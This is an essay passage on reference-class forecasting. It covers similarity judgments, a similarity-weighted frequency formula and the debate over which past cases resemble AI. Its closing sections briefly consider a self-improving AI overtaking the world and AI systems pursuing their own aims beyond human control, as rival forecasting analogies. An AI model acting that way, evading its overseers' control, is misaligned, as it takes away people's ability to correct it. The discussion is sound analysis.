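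Tversky's explanation is that a feature becomes more salient when it helps to sort the things on the list. He asked other students to sort the same sets of four countries into two pairs. When the set included Poland, 60 percent put Austria with Sweden, which left Poland with Hungary, both communist in 1977. When it included Norway instead, 96 percent put Austria with Hungary, which left the two Scandinavian countries together.

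Another explanation is that Norway took votes from Sweden, since people who think Austria is rather Scandinavian now have two countries to choose from. If we combine Norway's votes with Sweden's and Poland's with Hungary's, the Scandinavian or neutral side falls only from 49 to 40 percent. But Tversky found the same kind of effect when students ranked all the countries on a list, which vote splitting can't easily explain. The shifts for Austria, 35 percentage points for Sweden and 24 for Hungary, were also unusually large. Changing the third country moved choices by an average of 9 points across all 20 pairs of lists.

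Even a difference of 9 points is a problem for anyone who picks comparison cases from a list, because whether Austria resembles Sweden doesn't depend on whether someone has mentioned Norway. Similarly, a planner who compares her busway with railways and roads might judge it more or less like a railway after a colleague adds trams to the list.

### What the comparison fixes

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued that similarity was too flexible to explain how people form categories. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) gave a more hopeful answer to Goodman's challenge in *Respects for Similarity*. They agreed that similarity depends on the respects in which things are compared, but argued that the process of comparing two things in a given context largely fixes those respects, so similarity varies in orderly ways.

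They collected a good deal of evidence for this. People judge a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when they think of them as pets than when they have no context. When told that a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically explain that both are round and fluffy, while adults explain that both hold water and release it later. Novice physics students sort problems by surface features, whereas experts sort them by the principles needed to solve them. A manager who compares a new olefin plant only with other olefin plants may also be relying on surface features.

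In one of their own experiments, Medin and colleagues showed 24 students pairs of drawings and asked them to list what the two had in common and how they differed. Some drawings were ambiguous. One had either three prongs or four, depending on whether the last bump counted as a prong. Half the students saw it next to a shape that clearly had three prongs, and the others next to one that clearly had four. About 16 students described a typical ambiguous drawing in the way that matched the one beside it, and about 5 in the way that didn't. Students matched the drawings this way even when listing differences. Someone who saw the ambiguous shape next to the four-pronged one might write that one of its four prongs was warped. When the drawings were clear, students mostly listed features that set the two apart.

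So people may not have a complete list of features before they start comparing. This goes further than Tversky, whose account puts the features before the comparison. It suggests that when a new project is still unclear, forecasters may attribute features to it from whichever precedent someone happens to compare it with.

Medin and colleagues also answer Goodman's claim that "similar" adds nothing once someone has named the respect in which two things are similar. Most judgments of similarity combine many properties, and how people combine them affects the result. People also use similarity to guess at unobserved properties. A hiker who meets an unfamiliar snake that looks more like a rattlesnake than a garter snake will keep her distance. She infers from the markings it shares with a rattlesnake that it shares something else too, which is how an analogy works.

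This is a good reply to anyone who thinks similarity is arbitrary, but it is less useful to the forecaster, because a judgment can be orderly and still be wrong. Tversky could predict the effect of Norway on Austria, yet a forecaster would want to remove it. The hiker, however, has a purpose, which her choice of features can serve well or badly. If markings were no guide to venom where she hikes, she would be comparing the wrong features.

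### Emeralds and whales

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took up that difference between useful and useless comparisons in "Natural Kinds" (1969), partly in response to an earlier puzzle of Goodman's. In the puzzle, a thing is *grue* if someone examines it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is both green and grue. So the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the second implies that any emerald nobody examines before 2050 is blue. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a theorem that covers both grue and his own ugly duckling.

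Quine answered that green things form a kind and grue things don't. Observing some members of a class is a reason to expect the same of the others only if the class is a kind. He thought that people and animals are born with a rough sense of kinds. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, he points out that an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without a built-in spacing of qualities, the animal could never form a habit, because "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different". This claim about learning is very close to the ugly duckling theorem.

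Nothing so far guarantees that the built-in sense of similarity is reliable. Quine, in an extract reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), explains that natural selection presumably favoured a sense of similarity that fitted regularities in nature, because it led to successful expectations. People then revise it as they grow up, and scientists revise it further. Whales look like fish, so someone who had seen only their shape might expect them to have gills. A zoologist who groups them with mammals will correctly expect lungs and milk. Both groupings rest on real likenesses, but the second is better for predicting anatomy.

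A sceptic can reply that every past success of "green" was also a success of "grue", so the record can't show that "green" will keep working. Quine doesn't really refute this. But the doubt applies to every forecast, including one based on a single precedent or on the inner workings of the case, so it can't be a special weakness of the outside view.

A more practical difficulty is that natural selection did not shape our sense of which transport projects are similar, and no mature science sorts such projects into kinds. Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sided with Goodman and held that there are only "relevant" kinds. One of his reasons was that "natural" is a poor word for artificial kinds such as musical works and types of machinery, and most of a planner's reference classes are artificial too. His complaint about the word seems fair, but it doesn't refute Quine's main point, because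 artificial kinds can still support predictions.

Suppose someone sorted Flyvbjerg's transport projects by the first letter of their names. The projects beginning with M would have something in common, but with enough projects, they would probably have gone over budget by about the same amount as those beginning with P. Rail projects, however, overran by much more than road projects, so knowing that a new project is a railway should change the forecast. Someone has to choose either way of sorting, but sorting by type of project is plainly better for forecasting.

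The objector is therefore right that the planner can't call her busway similar to a railway without deciding what matters, and that decision affects the similarity weight each past project gets in her forecast. But that doesn't make the decision arbitrary. Goodman's pilot compares bags by weight, though he would compare them differently if he were looking for his own suitcase. He is right to choose weight over colour when he has to fly the plane, because its balance depends on weight. The planner's purpose is just as definite, since she wants to predict a cost. Unlike the pilot, though, she may not know which features matter for her purpose.

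## Is a reference class an analogy with more cases?

Even if the planner has settled which features matter and how much, she still has to turn past cases into a forecast. The stronger version of the objection holds that she does this the same way with one case or a hundred, so a reference class is only an analogy with more cases. A formula from economic theory makes that claim precise enough to check.

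*Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies* (Billot, Gilboa and colleagues, 2005) starts with a physician who has to tell a patient how likely each outcome of a treatment is. She has records of many earlier patients, but they differ from this one in age, gender, heart condition and much else. Counting only exact matches may leave her with very few patients or none, while counting everybody equally ignores differences that could affect the result. The paper's formula counts everybody but gives more weight to patients who are more like the new one.

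### The formula

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the forecast is

p = (s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … + sₙyₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The forecaster has n past cases, and p is the probability she gives to the outcome in the present case. For each past case i, yᵢ is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and sᵢ is the case's *similarity weight*, the influence it has on the forecast because of its likeness to the present case. The probability p is the share of the total weight that belongs to cases in which the outcome occurred, so doubling every weight leaves p unchanged. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the forecaster works out this share for each.

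Suppose a city wants to know how likely its new tram line is to open more than a year late. It has records of five earlier lines, and only the first and fourth were that late, so the outcomes are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. The forecast depends on how much weight the city gives each earlier line.

| Method | Weights | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain base rate of all five | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
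| Reference class of the first, second and fourth | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| The first line as a single precedent | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 |
| Graded weights | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.5 / 2.3 | 0.65 |

All four forecasts come from the same calculation on the same records. A forecaster who uses a reference class gives each case in it a weight of one and every other case a weight of zero. Someone who argues from a single precedent gives all the weight to that case. Graded weights fall between these extremes.

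Kahneman and Tversky's proposed correction for book sales fits the pattern too. If the expert's estimate comes from one similar novel, the corrected estimate of 8,800 copies gives that novel 60 percent of the weight and spreads the other 40 percent evenly over the class.

The all-or-nothing weights are easy to overlook when a class has an ordinary name like "tram lines". They are explicit in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024), where algorithms build a class for each company whose sales growth they forecast. They compare the company with past observations of other firms on variables such as earlier sales growth and profit margins, and label each observation as inside or outside the class. An older method sorted firms into fixed bands by sales, so a firm near the top of a band shared a class with much smaller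 firms, while some of the firms closest to it in sales fell into the next band. Theising avoids this by building a new class around each firm, but an observation just inside the class still counts fully, while one just outside doesn't count at all.

A forecaster can combine a cut-off with graded weights. One rule in Bleile's *Essays on Case Based Belief Formation* (2014) drops every case below some level of similarity and weights the rest by how similar they are. With a cut-off of 0.5, the city would keep the first, second and fourth lines at weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and the forecast would be 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75. Lovallo and colleagues also mixed the two approaches in a method for forecasting film revenues.

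### What the axioms prove

A sceptic can object that this unity is too easy to achieve. If the records include both outcomes, some set of weights will produce any probability between 0 and 1. Someone who arrived at 0.30 by throwing dice could say afterwards that the two late lines had a combined weight of 3 and the other three a combined weight of 7. So being able to write a forecast in this form proves little.

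Billot and colleagues' theorem has more content because it is about how a forecaster's probabilities change when the records change. It rests on two axioms.

The *invariance* axiom requires that the order of the records not affect the forecast. A forecaster can still give recent cases more weight, because the date can be part of each case's description.

The *concatenation* axiom requires that when a forecaster combines two sets of records, her new forecast lie between the forecasts she would have made from each set alone, or equal them if they agree. Suppose one archive holds the first three tram lines and another holds the last two. With the graded weights, the first archive gives 0.9 / 1.6, or about 0.56, and the second gives 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The pooled forecast of 0.65 lies between them, closer to the first archive's figure because the lines in that archive have more of the total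 weight.

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, defend a version of this axiom with a story about a patient, Mary, who is considering an operation. She consults two doctors who reason in the same way but have worked in different hospitals. Both say the operation is more likely to succeed than to fail. If Mary sees no need for them to exchange records before she believes them, she is assuming that a conclusion supported by each set of records will also be supported by the two together. Most people find it reassuring when two experts agree.

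According to the theorem, if someone's forecasts satisfy both axioms and a technical condition holds, she forecasts as if she had given each past case a fixed weight and averaged the forecasts she would have made from each case alone. Her forecasts determine the weights except for their scale. Conversely, anyone who averages this way satisfies the axioms. Two further assumptions lead to the formula itself. An outcome that appears nowhere in the records must get a probability of zero, and swapping the names of the outcomes throughout the records must swap their probabilities.

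The proof is geometrical. If a tram line can open early, on time or late, a forecast is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one outcome. Take three sets of records, A, B and C, whose forecasts don't lie on a straight line. The forecast from all three together must lie on the line from A's forecast to the forecast from B and C pooled, and also on the line from B's forecast to the forecast from A and C pooled. Those lines cross at only one point, so a few forecasts fix the rest. With only two outcomes, all the forecasts lie on one line and the argument fails, so the tram example needs a separate theorem. *Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) supplies one for forecasts of a single number. It adds the condition that when all the past cases have the same description, the forecaster favours values close to their plain average.

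So the theorem recovers the weights from the probabilities forecasters give, without first assuming that they judge similarity. If a planner saw only the first two tram lines, the first late and the second not, and put the chance of delay at 9 in 14, her odds would be 9 to 5. On the formula, the first line would then have 1.8 times the weight of the second, even if she says she never compared them. This is good support for the objector's claim that forecasters act as if they had a similarity measure.

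The weights may not always measure similarity. Billot and colleagues call them similarities, but add that they need not have any particular properties. They may not even be symmetric, so a tram line could count heavily in a forecast about a busway while the busway counted for little in a forecast about the tram line. (Tversky's students' ratings of countries were also asymmetric.) A planner might also give a case little weight because its accounts are unreliable, even if it closely resembles her project. The theorem would still apply to her forecasts, because it proves that she weights cases, whatever her reasons for the weights.

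The result also doesn't help her choose the weights. Billot and colleagues compare it to the theorems behind Bayesian statistics, which require a person to start with some probabilities but leave open which ones. They think choosing the weights is ultimately an empirical question, to be answered by estimating them from past data.

### Coins, cars and wars

Even a plain frequency depends on what Gilboa and colleagues call "a judgment of similarity." To find out how often a coin lands heads, one tosses it many times and counts. But they point out that no two tosses are exactly alike. The mood of the person tossing the coin may differ, or a meteorite may slightly affect the Earth's gravity, and every toss has its own time and place. Counting the tosses as repetitions of one experiment means deciding that these differences don't matter.

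They compare the coin with a parked car that someone may steal and with Mary's operation. No two cars are identical, and two patients usually differ in more ways that matter, but on their view these are differences of degree. A forecaster treats coin tosses as equally similar almost without thinking, treats cars of one type in one neighbourhood the same way after a little more thought, and must weight patients unequally.

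The remark helps the objector less than it seems to. If even the frequency of heads depends on a judgment of similarity, then such a judgment can't be enough to make a forecast untrustworthy, because nobody distrusts a coin's record for that reason. We have a great deal of evidence that the tosser's mood doesn't affect how often coins land heads, but much less about which differences between transport projects matter. This shortage of evidence seems a better reason to doubt the planner's forecast.

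Their last example is the chance of a war in the Middle East within the next year, where they don't think the formula works. One problem is deciding what counts as one case. If each year is a case, a war that lasts three years may count three times, and two wars in one year may count once. Merging or splitting cases changes the base rate before anyone has compared them with the present. Past wars also affect the next one, since governments learn from them and may have reached, or failed to reach, the goals they fought for. The combination axiom that Gilboa and colleagues use assumes that past cases don't influence the present one in this way. Transport projects can break this assumption too. If planners read about earlier overruns and raise their estimates, those overruns have changed the chance of another.

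### Forecasts that don't fit

The formula also excludes some sensible ways of forecasting. It can never give a value outside the range of past outcomes, so it can't continue a trend. For the fourth metro extension, a weighted average of the earlier costs can be at most 3 billion, whatever the weights, while the straight line gave 4 billion. Gilboa and colleagues explain that using the formula means reasoning from cases to a case, whereas fitting a line means reasoning from cases to a rule and then from the rule to a new case. An engineer who adds up the cost of the concrete and the labour isn't averaging past outcomes either. Since not every forecast has the formula's form, it is informative to say that a reference class and a single precedent share it.

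Neither of them strictly satisfies the original axioms, though. Billot and colleagues prove their theorem only for weights above zero. A forecaster who always follows the single closest case breaks the concatenation axiom, because when she pools two archives, she repeats the forecast from whichever one contains the closest case, and the axiom requires a value between the two. If none of the records belongs to a forecaster's reference class, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. These problems aren't serious for the comparison. If the city gave the excluded tram lines a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, the forecast from the class would still round to 0.67 and the forecast from the single precedent would be 0.997. Gilboa and colleagues also report that Jacob Leshno has extended the theorem to weights of zero.

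A more important exception arises when the forecaster learns from the records which features matter. Suppose ten hospitals have each given a treatment to 20 patients, of whom 12 recovered. In each hospital, four of the 20 patients smoked, and one of those four recovered. A doctor who sees only one hospital's records might reasonably think that four smokers are too few to show anything, and tell a new patient who smokes that her chance of recovery is 60 percent. If the doctors pool their records, they find that 10 of 40 smokers recovered, compared with 110 of 160 non-smokers. They should now tell her that her chance is closer to 25 percent. The concatenation axiom, however, requires a forecast of 60 percent from the pooled records, because each hospital's records alone led to that forecast.

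Billot and colleagues acknowledge that their axiom isn't plausible when the forecaster learns the similarity weights from the data. Gilboa and colleagues describe a physician who studies many cases and suddenly notices what they have in common. The doctors in the example reasonably used the records to decide which patients resemble the new one, but the formula applies only after someone has decided this.

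### One case or ten thousand

The formula gives odd results when there is very little data. If the records contain only one tram line and it was late, the formula gives the next line a 100% probability of being late, however little the two have in common, because the single weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Billot and colleagues admit that this is "quite extreme" and say they intend the formula for large databases.

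Few people who cite a precedent would claim certainty. The editor with her one similar crime novel would probably admit that the new one might flop. Her caution most likely comes from other novels she remembers. In the tram example, giving the first line a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 0.1 lowers the forecast from 1 to 1.1 / 1.4, or about 0.79. Someone who hedges this way is already using a small part of a reference class.

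The problem also affects larger sets of records, because repeating a set any number of times leaves the forecast unchanged. One late tram line and 10,000 identical late tram lines both give lateness a probability of 1. Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2008), in *Multiple Priors as Similarity Weighted Frequencies*, find this counterintuitive, since 10,000 observations are much stronger evidence than one. In their version, the forecaster gives a range of probabilities, which can narrow as the records grow. To allow this, they require the pooling axiom to hold only for sets of records of equal size.

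They illustrate the idea with draws from an urn of black and white balls. The range for the chance of white is the observed frequency plus or minus ε/T, where T is the number of draws and ε reflects the forecaster's caution. If ε is 2 and 6 of 10 balls were white, the chance of white lies between 40 and 80 percent. If 60 of 100 were white, it lies between 58 and 62 percent. (Ordinary sampling error shrinks more slowly, with the square root of the number of draws.) The similarity weights in this theory don't depend on the number of cases, so two forecasters can weight cases by the same rule and still differ greatly in how confident they should be.

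This is why the shared formula doesn't support the strongest version of the objection, that a base rate deserves no more trust than a striking example. Suppose the new tram line has a 40 percent chance of being late, as every past line did. Two forecasters use the same formula and both judge the lines to be alike. One relies on a single past line, so she predicts either 0 or 100 percent and is wrong by 40 or 60 points. The other averages 25 past lines and, if their delays were independent, will be within about 10 points roughly two times in three.

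The standard way to measure how many equally weighted cases a weighted average is worth is to divide the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. This gives 1 for the single precedent, 3 for the class of three, 5 for all five lines and 2.3² / 1.47, or about 3.6, for the graded weights. So the methods in the table differ by degrees in how much they leave to chance. The measure assumes that the cases are independent, and five lines built by one contractor during one steel shortage may be worth little more than one. It also doesn't account for whether the cases resemble the present one. *Empirical Similarity*, by Gilboa and colleagues, describes a trade-off between the similarity of the cases and their number, since a few close cases leave more to chance and many distant ones may have a different base rate.

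In *Ambiguity, Data and Preferences for Information*, Guerdjikova and Eichberger distinguish doubt due to having few observations from doubt due to having dissimilar ones. Relying on a single close precedent mainly raises the first kind of doubt, while relying on a large mixed class mainly raises the second. The original formula describes a forecaster who has neither.

A reference class gives a good forecast only if the past cases had roughly the same chance of the outcome as the present one, whereas a single precedent does so only if the present case turns out the same way. Two tram lines could be alike in every feature the planner can observe, each with a 40 percent chance of delay, yet one might open on time and the other two years late.

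A class also shows how widely outcomes vary, as the records of the 117 couriers did in Shonubi's case. Theising requires at least 20 members in a class for this reason, and uses the whole spread of their later sales growth as the forecast. Suppose an analyst expects a company's sales to grow by 15 percent a year for three years. A precedent that grew that fast shows that such growth is possible, but if only 3 of 60 similar firms managed it, it is rare, and the analyst needs a good reason to expect it here.

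The spread can also show that the features used to pick the class don't help the planner much in predicting delays. If 20 tram lines match the new one on length, terrain and contractor, and their delays range evenly from nothing to four years, her forecast will still be very wide. If she had looked at just one of the 20 and found a delay of six months, she couldn't have known how little the three features helped.

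## Which past cases are like AI?

The city planning a tram line can look at other tram lines. People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence have argued for more than twenty years about which past cases to use, and they still don't agree. Much of the argument was between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both knew the psychologists' work on planning, but they disagreed about whether it applied to AI.

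The two positions were already clear on a mailing list in October 2005. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough to permit an outside view of AI. He thought analogies were no substitute because people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be. Hanson (2005), replying the same day under the same title, suggested using the class of cases in which someone predicted an event and said that nothing before it was similar. This was a clever reply because Yudkowsky's claim that AI had no precedent put his own prediction in that class. But the class consists of predictions, so it is evidence about how far to believe Yudkowsky and hardly any evidence about how AI would change the economy.

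### The great accelerations

Hanson set out a class of his own in June 2008, in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. By a "singularity" he meant an abrupt break with earlier trends, and the breaks he had in mind were jumps in the rate of growth. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering. Once farming began, the farming population doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has come to double about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast again. If the next jump were like the last two, growth would speed up by between 60 and 250 times, and Hanson concluded that the world economy would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three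 months, so his range is shorter than his own figures imply.)

This class has two members. Hanson mentioned two possible earlier ones, the start of brain growth in animals and something before that, but called them very speculative. He counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so if the eras have similar numbers of doublings, the next jump is overdue. If our era is more like the era of brain growth, which had sixteen, he would expect the jump by around 2075. Even after he had chosen eras of growth as his cases, his forecast depended on which eras he compared.

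Hanson left fire, writing, computers and plastics out of the class because none of them changed the basic rate of growth. Every case that remains did change it, so the class can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to do the same. It can only help estimate how big the jump in growth would be if AI caused one.

Hanson had a different argument for the likelihood. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so machines that could replace human workers would affect the whole economy, whereas even a revolution in manufacturing would affect less than a tenth of US output. He thought these machines would most likely be computer copies of scanned human brains. This argument is an inside view because it depends on how an economy works, not on a count of past cases, so the best-known outside view of AI relied partly on an inside view.

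### Death, sleep and candles

Yudkowsky replied the same month with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that just as waking and sleeping come from each other, the living must come from the dead, so our souls exist in the underworld. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a Plato who has read Kahneman makes this argument. Whenever his opponent, Phaecrinon, points out a difference between death and sleep, Plato answers that managers of late software projects also say their projects are different.

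Phaecrinon asks why death isn't more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cycles. If two people both claim to take the outside view, but each starts from a different self-evident class, how can they settle their dispute? Phaecrinon thinks people who disagree about the inner workings of a process can at least test their claims. Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who makes the good point that two people arguing about inner workings may only be converging on a mistake, and that either of two conflicting outside views might still be more reliable than the best inside view.

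Hanson was annoyed, and asked in the comments whether any social scientists were still reading the blog and what they thought of the implied charge that studies of social transitions are only "surface" analogies, no more trustworthy than Plato's. His complaint seems fair, because economists have a good deal of evidence about how innovations spread and add up, whereas Plato had none for his claims about souls.

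In a separate post, *Parsing The Parable*, Hanson denied that he had called his outside view the only one or the best one. Anyone who analyses a set of cases has to judge which to include, which variables describe them and how those variables are related, and the more uncertain the subject, the more room there is to disagree. But he argued that uncertainty hurts inside views too, because anyone taking an inside view also has to focus on a few factors and omit the rest. So Hanson accepted the first two steps of the objection to the outside view, but denied that they gave the inside view an advantage.

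### An inventor and a molecule

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length that November, mainly about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. Their posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson saw a less than 1 percent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

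One of Hanson's arguments rested on a single precedent. In 1962 the American engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, years before most people had imagined them. If a small group could get far ahead of everyone else this way, Engelbart's team looked like an ideal candidate. Yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should do any better.

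Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Even if it is apt, one failure is weak evidence against something that nobody expects to be common. If one such project in ten took over the world, a randomly chosen project would still fail nine times out of ten. Hanson had more to go on than that one failure, since he could not recall *any* small team that had gained sudden power this way.

Yudkowsky preferred to look back to the origin of life. For billions of years, he wrote, stars formed and burned out, and a star that lasted longer or shone brighter passed nothing on to the next. Then a molecule began to copy itself. Some copies contained errors, a few of those errors made better copiers, and improvements accumulated. Nobody could have predicted squirrels by extrapolating from stars. But he insisted that he mentioned the first replicator only to indicate how large an event he had in mind,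 not to extrapolate from it to AI.

He also objected to using the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI alike. Using it that way, he said, was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". Hanson answered that he had taken his categories from the economics of growth, where others had already tried them on many events. He also gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the next jump would *not* roughly continue his series, so he was not treating the series as a law.

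### Reference class tennis

A blogger called taw proposed a third class, which Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (February 2010). Taw grouped belief in the Singularity, which here means an explosive self-improvement of AI, with other "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil". Taw argued that none of those beliefs had ever come true, so there was no need to take this one seriously.

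Yudkowsky called this sort of dispute *reference class tennis*, because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. He said that if he had to pick a class for self-improving AI, it would be huge changes in how complex things are designed. He counted two earlier ones, the start of life and the change from evolution to human designers.

| Proposed by | Past cases | What they imply about AI |
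|---|---|---|
| Hanson | The starts of farming and of industry | Growth speeds up 60 to 250 times, and the economy doubles in weeks |
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | No new world comes |
| Yudkowsky | The start of life and the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious |

Yudkowsky complained that only hindsight could show who was right. If one AI rapidly improved itself and left everyone else behind, people would say that it had been like the origin of life and unlike the invention of agriculture. If the whole world economy sped up instead, they would say the reverse. If nothing much happened, they would say that the excitement had been like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. In each case they would be judging the similarity by the outcome, so they could not have used it to predict the outcome.

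He was right about that, but the three classes were not necessarily equally good in 2010. The success rate of zero depends heavily on what counts as a belief in a new world. Someone in 1800 who expected steam engines to transform how people lived and worked would have been correct. And even an unbroken record of failure does not justify a forecast of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that after n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(n + 2). By this rule, after 98 failed prophecies, the next would still have a 1 percent chance of coming true.

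Yudkowsky's class, like Hanson's, contains only changes that turned out to be huge, so it can't show that AI will be one of them. He probably wouldn't have minded this objection, because he said in the same post that he would rather make weak, vague predictions from causes than reason by analogy at all.

The post's title refers to a separate charge, that people cite the outside view to stop others from arguing. Yudkowsky thought it was reasonable to stop arguing in a case like homework, where a student has always finished a day or two before the deadline and there is little point in hearing why this time will be different. He thought this didn't apply to AI because it differs from each supposed precedent far more than one assignment differs from another. He complained that Hanson had nevertheless warned readers in 2008 to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception.

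Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and had given many responses besides that one projection. He said it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to end it, but maintained that he had in the 2008 post. The post's wording partly supports each of them, because Hanson went on to recommend an open mind, "but a wary open mind".

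Another exchange in the comments shows that people may agree on the past cases and still disagree about the forecast. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of future contact with aliens was to look at previous examples of contact. A critic asked why one shouldn't notice that contacts had become more peaceful as the parties became more advanced, and extrapolate to very peaceful aliens. If that trend is real, averaging the past contacts gives a grim forecast, while extending the trend gives a cheerful one.

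### Davidson's numbers

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to make this kind of reasoning explicit by estimating when someone would develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). He defined AGI as a computer program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He treated the attempts to build it as a series of trials, all of which had failed so far.

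Laplace's rule is the simplest way to turn a series of failures into a forecast. Suppose each year since 1956, when the field got its name, counts as one trial. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, and the rule gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20 percent, that AGI arrives in the next sixteen years. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 an implausible 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year.

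Writing for Open Philanthropy, Davidson found "severe problems" with this calculation and replaced Laplace's rule with a family of rules that includes it. He chose among them using common sense and reference classes from the history of technology. A simple version shows how much the forecast depends on the reference class. Let the chance of success after n failures be 1/(N + n). In Laplace's rule, N is 2. A forecaster who judges from past technologies that a project like this one has a 1 in 300 chance of success in its first year will set N at 300.

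| First-year chance suggested by the class | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

(These first-year chances are illustrative.) The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. The research group Epoch AI explains that Davidson used three definitions. Under one, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on the problem. Doubling that total counts as about 70 trials, however few calendar years it takes. So a rapidly growing field gets through trials faster, and AGI looks closer than it would if each calendar year counted as one trial.

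Davidson's central estimate was about an 8 percent chance by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

That is a wide range, but this approach handles rival classes better than reference class tennis does, because no one has to settle which class is right. A reader who thinks Davidson chose the wrong technologies can put in another number and see how much the answer changes. Judgment still enters, partly because Davidson sometimes used his sense of a reasonable final probability to limit the inputs. This is a sensible check on inputs that are guesses, but it also means that the forecast partly determined what the classes could contribute. Yudkowsky suspected in 2005 that analogies worked this way, though Davidson did it openly.

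The estimate is now mainly of historical interest. A method like this uses hardly any information about how capable AI systems are. With N at 300 and each year as a trial, the estimated chance of achieving AGI in the next year falls from 1 in 364 at the end of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the end of 2026, because six more years have passed without AGI. It would have fallen by the same amount if AI had made no progress in those years.

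### Electricity or a new species

The most prominent recent dispute is about whether AI resembles earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare it with electricity and the internet. They use "normal" to reject the idea, which they find among both optimists and pessimists, that AI is like "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since electricity and the internet both changed the world. They intend "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. The British magazine Prospect contrasted them with forecasters such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for predicting superhuman AI within a few years.

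They liken AI to earlier technologies in how it spreads. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from making products and from their *diffusion*, the stage when people adopt a product and adapt to it. Large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product. He points to a big gap between the two, and says that testing a model does not show whether the products built on it are useful. Electricity is the standard example of slow diffusion. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electric motors did little for the productivity of American factories until the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, because owners had to redesign their factories before they could benefit.

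People who compare AI to a new species have different past cases in mind. In the 2008 debate, Hanson wrote that humans had displaced chimps the way farmers later displaced hunters. The important difference from electricity is that chimps had no control over how fast humans spread, while factory owners could decide when to install motors, and many of them waited.

Electricity is the better guide if AI systems keep doing more or less what firms install them to do, but the displaced species are if AI systems come to pursue their own aims and people can't stop them. To choose between these cases, a forecaster has to judge whether people will keep control of AI, which is a large part of what she wanted to find out. The busway planner was in a much easier position because she knew her busway would have both tracks and vehicles, even though she didn't know which mattered more to the cost.

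A third group holds that AI no longer belongs in the class of technologies, or soon won't. Yudkowsky called self-improving AI "a new thing under the Sun" in 2008. More recently, the blogger oliviahelens says in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI might change what it means to be human more than any other technology in history. An average over past technologies could never produce that result, just as the average cost of the earlier metro extensions could not exceed the cost of the most expensive one. She may still be wrong, but the electricity comparison can't count as evidence against her claim, because it would look just as good if the claim were true.

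### Which outcome?

The same blogger concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but doesn't think that is the question that matters. Two people can therefore choose different past cases for AI without contradicting each other, as long as they are forecasting different things.

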